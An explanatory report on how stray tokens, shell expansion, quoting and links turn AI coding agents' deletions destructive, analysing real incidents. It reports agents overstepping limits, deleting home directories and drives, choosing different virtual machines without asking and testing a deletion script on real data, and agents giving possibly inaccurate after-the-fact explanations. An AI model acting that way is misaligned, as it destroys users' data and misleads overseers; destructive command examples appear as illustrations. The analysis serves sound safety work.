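# How single-token errors make an AI agent's commands destructive

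## How an AI agent writes and runs a command

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing an action, reading the result and repeating until the task ends. Programmers use agents to edit code, install software, run tests and delete old files. Agents do much of this work through the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Small differences in shell commands can matter a great deal. For example, `rm -rf ./build` deletes one folder named "build", but `rm -rf ./build ~` deletes that folder and then starts deleting the user's whole home directory, which the shell abbreviates as `~`. The second command differs only by an added space and tilde, which a language model may produce in a single step.

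### Tokens and probabilities

That single step is a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a symbol, or a space joined to what follows it. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding builds the list of possible tokens, or vocabulary, from the chunks that appear most often in a large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Each entry is only a number. If a vocabulary has one entry for ` ./` (the current folder) and another for ` /` (the top of the entire disk), the two numbers don't indicate that the second is the dangerous one, so the model has to learn the difference from its training text.

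At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives it in this form:

p(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has some probability, including ones that would be absurd or disastrous at that point. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

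Most systems let the developer adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after `rm -rf ./build` the model can only end the command, at 99.9%, or add a space and a tilde, at 0.1%. The odds are 999 to 1. Dividing the logits by T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so they become about a million to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 32 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability and is picked every time, which is called greedy decoding. At T = 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, very unlikely tokens occasionally come up and can spoil the text. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes this problem as an unreliable tail.

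Greedy decoding removes the randomness from token selection, but it selects the wrong token on every run if that token has the highest logit. A high score is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems because, as Aboulalaâ points out, high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct, and the training objective contains no term that refers to the world.

The probability of a whole piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

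p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Each factor depends on everything that comes before it, which is the part after the bar. For an agent, that includes the user's request, the earlier commands and their output, and the part of the current command already written. Writing one token at a time, each based on what precedes it, is called autoregressive generation. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the software appends each new token to the context and repeats the process until it reaches a stop token or a length limit. The process has no step for going back and removing a token.

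Once the tilde is in the line, the model conditions on it just as it does on the correct tokens. It now predicts what usually follows `rm -rf ./build ~`, which could plausibly be a slash, a folder name or the end of the command. If the end of the command has probability 0.6 at that point, the faulty ending has probability 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. That figure is low almost entirely because the tilde was unlikely, and the steps after it look ordinary. A model writing prose can correct itself in the next sentence, but a command leaves little room for that because a later word doesn't normally cancel an earlier one.

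### From the model to the shell

A language model produces only text, so separate software, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is a structured request to run something, such as a shell command, a file edit or a database query. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the local machine and the user's message. The model then outputs either a final reply or a tool call. In one example, the model calls a tool named `shell` with two arguments, the command `cat README.md` and the folder in which to run it. The model writes the whole call token by token, just as it writes prose.

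The harness runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a faulty command stays in the prompt at least until the conversation exceeds a set limit and Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer documentation for giving the company's Claude models shell access, describes the same division of labour. Claude writes a command, and the developer's application runs it and handles the timeouts and safety checks. In the minimal example, the application sends the command, followed by a line break, to a process running Bash, the most common shell on Linux. The process stays open between calls, so a change of folder twenty calls ago still determines which folder `./build` refers to.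 The model can also return several commands at once. The application then runs them in order and sends all the results back together, so the model has written the second command before the first has produced any output.

The model receives a command's result only after the command has finished, which is too late to stop a deletion. The result may not even show that anything was deleted, because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds unless it is run with an option that lists the files.

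### What the shell does to the line

The shell doesn't hand the line to `rm` as the model wrote it. Of the seven steps that the GNU Project's *3.1.1 Shell Operation* lists for Bash, running the program is the sixth. Before that, Bash breaks the line into words, works out its structure, and performs expansion, the replacement of symbols such as `~`, `$HOME` and `*` by actual text and paths. The order is fixed, as the GNU Project's *3.5 Shell Expansions* specifies:

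1. Brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}` into two words.
2. Tilde, variable and arithmetic expansion, together with command substitution (which inserts the output of another command), from left to right.
3. Word splitting, which cuts the results of unquoted substitutions apart at spaces.
4. Filename expansion, which handles wildcards such as `*`.
5. Removal of the quotation marks that have done their work.

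Apart from a few special variables that stand for lists, only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can turn one word into several. For `rm` every additional word is normally one more thing to delete. Take a user named ana who has a variable `OLD` with the value "old notes" and two log files in the current folder:

| Stage | Words in the command |
|---|---|
| As written | `rm` · `-r` · `~/tmp` · `$OLD` · `*.log` |
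| After tilde and variable expansion | `rm` · `-r` · `/home/ana/tmp` · `old notes` · `*.log` |
| After word splitting | `rm` · `-r` · `/home/ana/tmp` · `old` · `notes` · `*.log` |
| After filename expansion | `rm` · `-r` · `/home/ana/tmp` · `old` · `notes` · `a.log` · `b.log` |

Three targets have become five, and the folder "old notes" isn't among them. Double quotes around `$OLD` would have kept its two words together.

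The result of the wildcard step depends on which files exist when Bash expands the pattern. Bash replaces the pattern with a sorted list of matching names, leaving out names that begin with a dot unless the pattern also starts with one. If nothing matches, Bash passes the pattern on unchanged by default, as the GNU Project's *3.5.8 Filename Expansion* explains. One `*` can therefore match two files or twenty thousand, and a reader can't tell how many from the command alone.

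A program receives a command's words only after the shell has expanded them. Bash Hackers Wiki's *Expansions and substitutions* gives the example of `echo`, a command that prints its arguments. If an argument is a variable, `echo` receives the text the variable contained, not the variable itself. Similarly, `rm` receives `/home/ana/tmp` with no record of whether someone typed that path in full or the shell expanded it from a tilde, so it has no basis for flagging the path as a possible mistake.

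`rm` doesn't usually ask for confirmation either. The `-i` option makes it prompt before every file, and `-I` makes it prompt once if the command names more than three files or deletes folders recursively. Without these options, according to the GNU Project's *rm* manual, it prompts only if the file is write-protected, the input comes from a terminal, and the `-f` option is absent. In Anthropic's example, the Bash process takes its input from a pipe, not a terminal, so `rm` wouldn't prompt even without `-f`. Adding `-i` doesn't help much in that setup, because the session can't run commands that wait for an answer. With `-f`, `rm` also silently ignores nonexistent files, so a misspelt path produces no warning. By default, `rm` won't delete `/` recursively, but this protection doesn't cover the home directory.

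`rm` deletes a file without keeping a copy. It removes the file's name from its folder and frees the space, whereas a desktop file manager moves the file to a trash folder first. According to the GNU manual, the contents can usually be recovered. In the version of the manual page that Arch Linux publishes, only some of the contents might be recoverable, "given sufficient expertise and/or time". Such recovery is not equivalent to an undo command. A destructive command deletes or overwrites data in a way that nobody can readily undo, so running `rm` on the wrong path is destructive if the agent's user has no backup.

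### Two meanings of "tail"

People often describe these failures as "in the tail", which can mean two things. It can mean a rare severe error, which is very unlikely but very damaging, like the extra tilde (one chance in a thousand or far less). It can also mean a late error, which happens near the end of something, such as in the last argument of a command, the last lines of a long response, or the last hour of a session.

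How rare an error is, how late in a session it occurs and how much damage it does are separate matters. An agent can wipe a disk with its first command of the day, which is rare and severe but not late. A misspelled word in its closing message is late but harmless. An extra path at the end of a command, six hours into a session, is both late and severe. Evidence that errors are rare does not show whether they cluster late, and a finding that models get worse over long sessions does not show that the additional errors are severe. The unreliable tail of a token distribution consists of low-probability tokens, whatever damage they would do, and most of them do no more damage than an odd choice of word.

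### Slips and misjudgements

A destructive command can also come from either an unintended action or a bad decision, a distinction drawn from the psychology of human error. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended, such as putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. Norman called these slips, and set aside errors in choosing goals and making decisions. One case resembles the stray tilde. In an experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was expecting commands would destroy the entire manuscript and then lose the ability to undo the damage.

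James Reason defined this distinction more formally in 1990, and the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces his definitions. Slips and lapses are failures in carrying out or remembering a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was adequate. Mistakes are failures of judgement or inference in choosing the objective or the means, whether or not the actions go according to plan. A later chapter by Reason, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives a medical example of each. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to work out the dose has made a mistake. Reason also warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must have come from a monumental blunder. The kind of action slip that is funny when someone switches on the kettle instead of the toaster was part of a catastrophe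 when it happened in the control room at Chernobyl.

For agents, a slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention, such as adding one argument too many. A misjudgement is an action that goes as intended, but the intention rests on a false belief or exceeds what the user allowed. Reason calls this a "mistake", but that word is too loose in everyday English. Here, "intention" and "belief" refer to the plan and factual assumptions that appear in the model's text before the command, without implying that the model has a mind like the ones Norman and Reason studied.

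This report separates slips from misjudgements slightly differently than Norman did. Norman counted the text-editor accident as a slip, a "mode error", because the person's action was right for the situation they thought they were in. An agent makes much the same error when it deletes everything in the current folder, assuming it is in the build folder when it is in the home directory. This report counts that as a misjudgement because the tokens match the agent's plan. Sampling them more carefully would only produce the same command more reliably.

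Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the build folder, and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build ~/data`. The model may have just written that it will delete only the build folder, then added the second path because sampling happened to pick an unlikely token. This error is a slip, and a lower temperature would have made it less likely. Alternatively, the model may have written that it can delete both folders because `~/data` contains only temporary copies that the next build will recreate, when the folder actually holds the user's only copy of a year's measurements. Given that plan, `~/data` was the most likely continuation, so a lower temperature would have made the deletion more likely. The shell expands the command identically in both cases, and `rm` deletes the same files. If the model wrote nothing before the command, it may be impossible to tell from the log which error occurred.

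## How one extra path, space, flag or wildcard destroys data

A stray tilde or space, an empty variable, or a misplaced flag can turn an ordinary deletion into a destructive one, and the two versions of the command often look nearly identical. The examples below run in Bash, except the one marked PowerShell.

| Change | Safe | Destructive | What the destructive version deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
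| Extra argument | `rm -rf tests/ plan/` | `rm -rf tests/ plan/ ~/` | Both folders and the home directory |
| Stray space | `rm *.o` | `rm * .o` | Every visible file in the current folder |
| Empty variable | `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` with `OUT` set to `/srv/old` | The same line with `OUT` empty | Everything on the disk that the user has permission to delete |
| Missing semicolon | `HOME=/tmp/t; rm -rf "$HOME"` | `HOME=/tmp/t rm -rf "$HOME"` | The real home directory |
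| Order of flags | `find logs -name '*.tmp' -delete` | `find logs -delete -name '*.tmp'` | The whole `logs` folder |
| Quoting (PowerShell) | `cmd /c 'rmdir /s /q "old"'` | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"old\""` | Potentially the whole current drive |
| Path through a link | `rm -rf env/data` | `rm -rf env/data/*` | The files in the folder that the link points to |

Some of these errors are shell surprises, in which the plan is reasonable and the command matches it, but the shell turns the command into something the plan didn't include. A shell surprise is strictly a misjudgement, because it rests on a false belief. But that belief is about the shell's rules, so rereading the plan or the command may not reveal anything wrong.

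Most public evidence about agents deleting files comes from the people who lost them. Their posts are good evidence that something went missing, and some include the command. The cause is harder to establish because the explanation often comes from the agent, which generates it afterward from the conversation or a log. Such an explanation can be plausible but false.

### An extra argument

In December 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in a post, was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets are project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the user's home directory, which holds their documents.

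The diagnosis in Willison (2025) comes from Claude, which read the user's log and concluded that the earlier Claude Code session "accidentally included" the last path. The log is reasonable evidence of which command ran, but it can't show that the path was an accident because it doesn't record the probabilities from which the model drew each token.

An extra token is the simplest explanation, but the project may also have contained a folder literally named `~`. This usually happens when someone puts quotation marks around the tilde when creating a folder, which stops the shell from expanding it. A listing of the project would then show `~` next to `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, and an agent deleting all four could write this command. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes such a case from November 2025, in which Claude Code tried to remove a folder named `~` with an unquoted `rm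 -rf ~`. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories, but the mechanism is easy to check. `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the folder safely, because Bash doesn't expand a tilde in the middle of a path.

The November case is a shell surprise. The December case looks like a slip, but ruling out the other explanation would require a listing of the project folder from just before the deletion.

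### A stray space

Programmers use `rm *.o` to delete object files, the intermediate files that a compiler produces. The extra space in `rm * .o` splits the argument in two. The first, `*`, matches every visible file and folder, and the second names a file, `.o`, that probably doesn't exist. `rm` deletes all the ordinary files, including the source code, before it reports that it can't find `.o`. It leaves the folders because the command lacks `-r`.

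A language model can make this error in a single step because `.o` with and without a leading space may be separate tokens.

The position of a wildcard also matters. `rm -rf build/*` empties the build folder, apart from hidden files. `rm -rf build*` deletes the folder, `build-notes`, `build.old` and anything else whose name begins with "build". `rm -rf build *` deletes the folder and every other visible file and folder in the same directory.

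The best-known accident of this kind involved a person, not a language model. Bumblebee was a third-party program that supported Nvidia's switchable laptop graphics on Linux. In 2011, line 351 of its installer read:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The developer had meant to delete one folder deep inside `/usr`, the directory that holds most of a Linux system's software. Santos explains in *It Happened* that the space after `/usr` split the path in two. `rm` deleted all of `/usr` and then silently skipped a second folder that probably didn't exist. The user who reported the bug had to reinstall Linux, and another wrote to a mailing list that the installation had stopped halfway and left no `/usr` directory. Martin replied to that message in *Re*, apologising for the bug and saying it was fixed; the fix was to remove the space.

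This was a slip, and the evidence is unusually good because the faulty line, the correction and the developer's apology are all public. The bug was also easy to reproduce, because a script contains the same error every time it runs. But an agent writes a new command each time, so it may get the same deletion right a thousand times before getting it wrong once, and repeating the task may not reproduce the error.

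### An empty variable

A command can also become destructive without any change to its text. RodHat's *The variable was empty and rm took the slash with it* (2026) describes a script for installing new releases of a program. For years it had cleared out the old release with this line:

`rm -rf "$DEPLOY_ROOT"/*`

Then someone renamed the variable to `DEPLOY_DIR` in the configuration file but not in the script. Bash replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the line became `rm -rf /*`. Bash then replaced `/*` with the names of everything at the top level of the disk, such as `/bin`, `/etc` and `/home`. The safeguard in `rm` against deleting `/` didn't apply, because `/` wasn't on the list that `rm` received. The quotation marks around the variable didn't help either, because there was no value to keep in one piece.

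Steam for Linux, Valve's platform for buying and running games, had the same fault in January 2015. Its startup script contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, meant to empty Steam's own folder. The developer had put the comment "# Scary!" just before that line, according to CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*.

Users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, traced the problem to an earlier line, which Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces:

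`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

`$0` is the name used to start the script, including any path. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally leaves the script's folder. `cd` moves to that folder, and `echo $PWD` prints its full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. Because of the `&&`, `echo` runs only if `cd` succeeds, so `STEAMROOT` is empty if `cd` fails.

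The value would be empty if the script's name had no slash in it. Bash's `${0%/*}` leaves such a name unchanged, so the script would try to `cd` into a file, which fails. Virtual Curiosities also attributes the empty value to a name with no slash, but wrongly says that `${0%/*}` itself would produce nothing.

Bash's `set -u` setting stops a script when it reaches an unset variable. It would have caught the renamed `DEPLOY_ROOT` but not `STEAMROOT`, which the script had accidentally set to an empty string.

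The user who reported the Steam bug had moved Steam's folder to another drive and left a link in its place. Steam crashed, reinstalled itself and seemed to work, but it had deleted everything the user owned, including the contents of a 3-terabyte backup drive. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) warned that the bug could reach a user's files on every drive. The operating system survived because an ordinary user doesn't have permission to delete it, according to CIO. Valve had received "only a handful" of reports and had not yet reproduced the fault, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. Users who read the code explained convincingly what an empty `STEAMROOT` would do, but less convincingly what emptied it on each machine.

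In the Steam deletion, the developer wrote the intended line, but the shell did something unexpected when the variable had no value. An agent can cause the same problem by setting a variable in one tool call and using it in the next. If the harness starts a new shell for each call, the variable will be unset in the second.

### A variable with the wrong path in it

`HOME` normally holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. To test a program without disturbing the real settings, a developer can temporarily point `HOME` to an empty folder and delete that folder afterwards. This technique is reasonable, but its last step, `rm -rf "$HOME"`, is safe only while `HOME` still points to the temporary folder.

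Omitting a semicolon can make a command delete the user's home directory. In `HOME=/tmp/t; rm -rf "$HOME"`, Bash changes the variable before running `rm`, so `rm` receives `/tmp/t`. Without the semicolon, the assignment applies only to the environment of the `rm` process. Bash expands `$HOME` before the new value takes effect, so `rm` receives the real home directory.

OpenAI said a mistake with `$HOME` was the main reason one of its models deleted users' files in July 2026. On July 10, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the model was doing a cleanup task in Codex's highly autonomous Ultra mode when a sub-agent, a second agent working on part of the task, reportedly "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`.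 Shumer stopped it partway through.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, then published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access to the machine, with no sandbox or automatic review, and the model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory. The model then made "an honest mistake" and deleted `$HOME` instead.

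This is better evidence than a single user's post, because it covers several incidents and comes from the company that runs the model. But it is a short statement from a company with a reputation to protect, and it doesn't include the commands. News reports made the mechanism even less clear. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* first describes the model as accidentally clearing the variable, which would not in itself delete anything, and then gives Sottiaux's version.

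"An honest mistake" could refer to a slip or a shell surprise, and Sottiaux's description fits both. The model may have meant to delete the temporary folder but written `$HOME` instead of the folder's name. Or it may have written `$HOME` deliberately, assuming the variable still held the temporary path. In Shumer's case, if the model itself wrote out `/Users/mattsdevbox`, the shell had no variable to expand, and the error was already in the model's text. If a log recorded the path only after expansion, the shell may have supplied it.

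The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* also points to evidence of a more deliberate problem in OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's testing and behaviour. The card had already described the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user. In one example, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them and chose three others. This was a misjudgement, since the model selected the wrong machines as part of its plan.

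The `$HOME` explanation may not account for every complaint. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database, which normally wouldn't be in anyone's home directory. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, cautions that a few users' claims, even one as persuasive as Shumer's, don't statistically prove that the model alone was to blame. OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and announced additional safeguards.

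A different variable may have caused a loss the following month. On August 26, 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot reported that Claude had deleted his home directory while building a tool to stop agents from filling up `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He had given the task to Claude Fable. Fable started reviewing its own design, which triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the work passed first to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

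In the thread *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` might cause a deletion to reach files elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp` and tested it by trying to delete the home directory, but the script didn't block the attempt.

The press gave a different account. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* refers to a "fatal variable collision". A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), describes how this worked. The test passed, with the script correctly identifying the home directory as something it must not delete. Then came a separate step to remove the test's temporary files. That step reused the variable from the test, which still held the path of the home directory. In simplified form, the difference would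 be this:

| Step | Safe | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a path to test | `target="$HOME"` | `target="$HOME"` |
| Check that the script refuses it | `check "$target"` | `check "$target"` |
| Remove the test files | `rm -rf "$scratch"` | `rm -rf "$target"` |

If the agent used the wrong variable name, that was a slip, because the plan was to delete the temporary files. Guillemot doesn't mention such a variable in his posts. If his version is right, the agent misjudged by deliberately running an unproven deletion script on real data when it could have used a dummy folder. Reading the script would show which version is right.

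Both news reports raise the possibility that the switch to an older model contributed, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether Fable would have avoided the error. The loss was smaller than Guillemot's opening "It's all gone" suggested. Later in the thread, he said that many of the files were on GitHub and that Codex had pieced together others from fragments on the disk.

### Flags and their order

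The `find` command searches a folder and can act on what it finds. `find logs -name '*.tmp' -delete` deletes the temporary files in `logs`, but putting `-delete` before `-name`, as in `find logs -delete -name '*.tmp'`, deletes the whole folder.

The order matters because `find` treats `-name` and `-delete` as one expression, which it evaluates from left to right for each file. If the name test comes first, `report.txt` fails it and `find` moves on to the next file. If `-delete` comes first, `find` deletes `report.txt` and only then checks whether its name ends in `.tmp`. Many other programs accept their options in any order, so the destructive version doesn't look wrong to someone used to them. A model that meant to delete only temporary files and put the flags in the wrong order by chance has made a slip. If it misunderstood the rule, the error is a shell surprise in the broad sense, although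 `find` applies the rule, not the shell.

A single extra letter can make a command delete more files. In Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, `git clean -fd` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, except those the project has told it to ignore. `git clean -fdx` also deletes the ignored files, which often include passwords and local databases that exist nowhere else.

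Other flags remove a chance to notice the mistake. On Windows, `rmdir /s` deletes a folder and everything in it, and adding `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. `/q` doesn't change which folder `rmdir` deletes, but if the path is mistakenly `D:\`, nobody is asked to confirm it before the deletion starts. With or without `/q`, `rmdir` doesn't move the deleted files to the Recycle Bin.

### Quoting and backslashes on Windows

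An agent's command on Windows may pass through two shells. The harness sends it to PowerShell, which starts the older shell, `cmd`, to run `rmdir`. The shells have different rules for quotation marks, so a path quoted correctly for one can be wrong for the other.

A user of Codex described a possible example on OpenAI's forum, in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. The agent was supposed to delete a small test folder named `qa,comma`, and ran:

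`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`

In many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text instead of the end of it. PowerShell uses a backtick for this. If PowerShell receives the line exactly as written, it ends the text at the second quotation mark. The text is then `rmdir /s /q \`, and `cmd` interprets a lone backslash as the root directory of the current drive.

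The user inferred a slightly different failure. The command ran for about 14 seconds before timing out, far too long for a tiny folder, and left the project folder in place but almost empty. Windows can delete the contents of the folder a command is running in but not the folder itself, so the user concluded that the path had been lost and `rmdir` had run on the current folder instead. A lone backslash would have put the whole drive at risk, and the user doesn't report damage beyond the project, though the timeout could have cut the deletion short. Another layer of software may also have removed the backslashes before PowerShell received the line. An OpenAI staff member escalated the report without confirming a cause. The shell probably handled the command in an unexpected way, since the agent's command names the right folder, but the thread doesn't include a successful reproduction.

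Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, caused a larger loss in 2026. In *Agent wiped D*, a user describes asking the agent to delete the files it had downloaded during the session. The first attempt failed because one of the programs was still running. The agent then ran `rmdir /s /q` through PowerShell and `cmd`, which deleted about 80 gigabytes from the D: drive. Folders in use by running programs survived.

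A Cursor staff member replied that this sounded like incorrect quoting between the two shells, which "collapses the path to the drive root", and that the company was already tracking the bug. A quoting error is therefore the most likely explanation, but the staff member inferred it from the symptoms, and the full command doesn't appear in the thread. Another participant suggested that Cursor might have opened with the entire drive as its working folder. That could explain why the agent could reach the other files, but not why it tried to delete them.

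Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's D: drive in late 2025. The user, Tassos M, was building a program to sort photos and needed the project's cache cleared. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) gives the command it ran as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The agent checked its logs and attributed the deletion to a path parsing error.

That explanation is hard to match to the command. `d:\` clearly refers to the top of the D: drive, and no shell would need to misread it. If the model wrote exactly that, it made the mistake before the shell was involved, through either a slip or a false belief about where the cache was. If the log shows only what was left of a longer path after a quoting failure, the mistake came from unexpected shell behaviour. The evidence doesn't favour either account. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive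 and then apologized* traces the story to the user's Reddit post and video, and attributes the lack of a confirmation prompt to Antigravity's Turbo mode.

A second Antigravity user reported a similar loss, on the C: drive, on July 21, 2026. The user had told the agent to stop a download, delete the folders from that session and start again. In *CRITICAL BUG*, the user's thread on Google's developer forum, the agent apologizes and gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which it calls a syntax error. PowerShell would produce exactly this fragment from a command with backslashes before its quotation marks. That suggests unexpected shell behavior, but the apology is the only source for the command and doesn't show what, if anything, followed the backslash.

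The user's description of the incident changed over the same thread. In the first post, the user wrote that decades of files were unrecoverable and that the agent ran commands without supervision. In a later post, the user wrote that most of the files were safe in the cloud, and that the tool asks for permission so often that users get into the habit of clicking "approve".

### Links that lead out of the folder

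A folder can contain a link to another folder elsewhere on the disk. Opening the link shows the other folder's files as if they were inside the first one. If `env/data` is a link, `rm -rf env/data` removes only the link. But `rm -rf env/data/*` deletes files in the linked folder, because Bash follows the link when it expands the wildcard and passes the paths of those files to `rm`.

In September 2026 an agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data and had to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions, a type of Windows link. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, where it deleted about 48,000 files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion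 took just over 100 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery. Git normally keeps that history in a hidden folder inside the project, so it offers little protection against losing the project folder unless there is a copy on another machine.

SC Media UK's report is a summary of Fadilpašić's TechRadar article, so the two aren't independent. On their account, the agent was wrong about what the testing environment contained, which makes the deletion a misjudgement. It would be closer to a shell surprise if the agent knew about the junctions and expected its deletion command to stop at them. The exact command and whatever the agent wrote before running it would help to distinguish the two.

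### The right command for the wrong folder

Sometimes a reader could find no error in the command's text. In August 2026 a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove it. That path was the user's actual profile folder, and the model afterwards replied, "Sorry, typo."

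The confusion probably arose because the agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, which writes `C:\Users\harih` as `/c/Users/harih`. On a Linux machine, a folder with that path would be unusual, and a backup program given a Windows path might well have created it by mistake, so deleting it would be a sensible cleanup. In the Unix-style shell on Windows, the path refers to the folder that holds the user's documents and settings, so the same command would delete them.

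The account rests on one Reddit post and Tom's Hardware's interpretation of it, and the two differ on the damage. The user wrote that the agent had deleted the "entire drive", while Tom's Hardware describes the loss of the profile folder, which fits the command better. If the reconstruction is right, the model mistook `/c/Users/harih/` for a misplaced backup and wrote the correct command to delete it, so the error was a misjudgement rather than a typo. Checking the command against the plan would not have caught it, but listing the folder's contents first would probably have shown that it wasn't a backup.

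## Where the wrong token comes from

The log of Claude Code's December 2025 command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, doesn't show whether the final `~/` was the most likely token or had one chance in ten million.

An unwanted token can come from leftover probability, a wrong decision to stop or continue, a copying error, how the tokenizer divides text, or a fault in the software that runs the model. These causes overlap. For example, a model that wrongly continues a list may then copy the wrong path into it.

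### Leftover probability

Because softmax never gives a token zero probability, a model that puts nearly all the probability on ending the command after `plan/` still leaves a little for `~/`, a Thai letter and every other token in its vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 tokens would be wrong at this point and that each has a one in a hundred million chance of being picked. Sampling would then pick a wrong token about once in every thousand such draws, even though it would almost never pick any particular one.

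Training favors keeping this remainder. The usual penalty for each token of training text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is zero, the penalty is infinite, while reserving a thousandth of the probability for surprises adds only about 0.001 per token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) notes that a model used to rank existing texts must give even a poor text some probability, so that it can rank above a worse one, but that when a model writes new text, it would be better if poor continuations had none.

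The shape of the network also limits how precisely it can rule out tokens. It computes all its scores from the hidden state, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the vocabulary. A few thousand numbers can't set 100,000 scores independently in every context. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) connects this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, to the unnatural words that appear when software samples from the full distribution.

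*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) likewise attributes incoherent text to sampling from the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens. Its evidence comes from prose generated by older models, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often such errors occur in shell commands from current models, which may give absurd tokens far less probability. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

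This kind of error would be easy to recognise in a record of the probabilities. One sensible token, such as the one that ends the command, would have nearly all the probability, perhaps 0.999, and the token that the software drew would rank thousands of places lower. Greedy decoding would have ended the command correctly.

### Stopping or adding another item

After `plan/`, the model can end the command or begin another argument. In a tool call, ending it usually means writing the quotation mark that closes the command text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model adds another argument with probability 0.001, and that when it does, the argument is `~/` with probability 0.0001:

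0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

The error then occurs, on average, once in ten million commands like this one. If a space followed by `~/` is a single token, the model makes the choice in one draw instead of two. In that case, 0.001 is the combined probability of all the tokens that could begin another argument, and 0.0001 is the fraction of that probability that belongs to `~/`.

The calculation is useful because the two factors can change for different reasons. If the user asked the agent to delete "the old planning folders" without saying how many there were, the chance of another argument might rise to 0.1, and the error would occur once in 100,000 commands. If a listing of the project showed a folder named `~`, the second factor might rise to 0.5, and the error would occur once in 2,000 commands even if the first factor stayed at 0.001. In that case, the error would be a shell surprise rather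 than a slip.

Models learn from examples when to stop, and they can learn the wrong cue. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained to predict an end-of-sequence token with networks trained without one. The experimenters made both kinds continue to the correct length, so neither could fail by stopping early. The networks trained to predict the end did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Their internal states tracked how much they had written, but this tracking failed beyond the lengths seen in training. A command with four arguments is well within the lengths in any current model's training data, so this result explains errors in long outputs better than it explains a stray `~/`.

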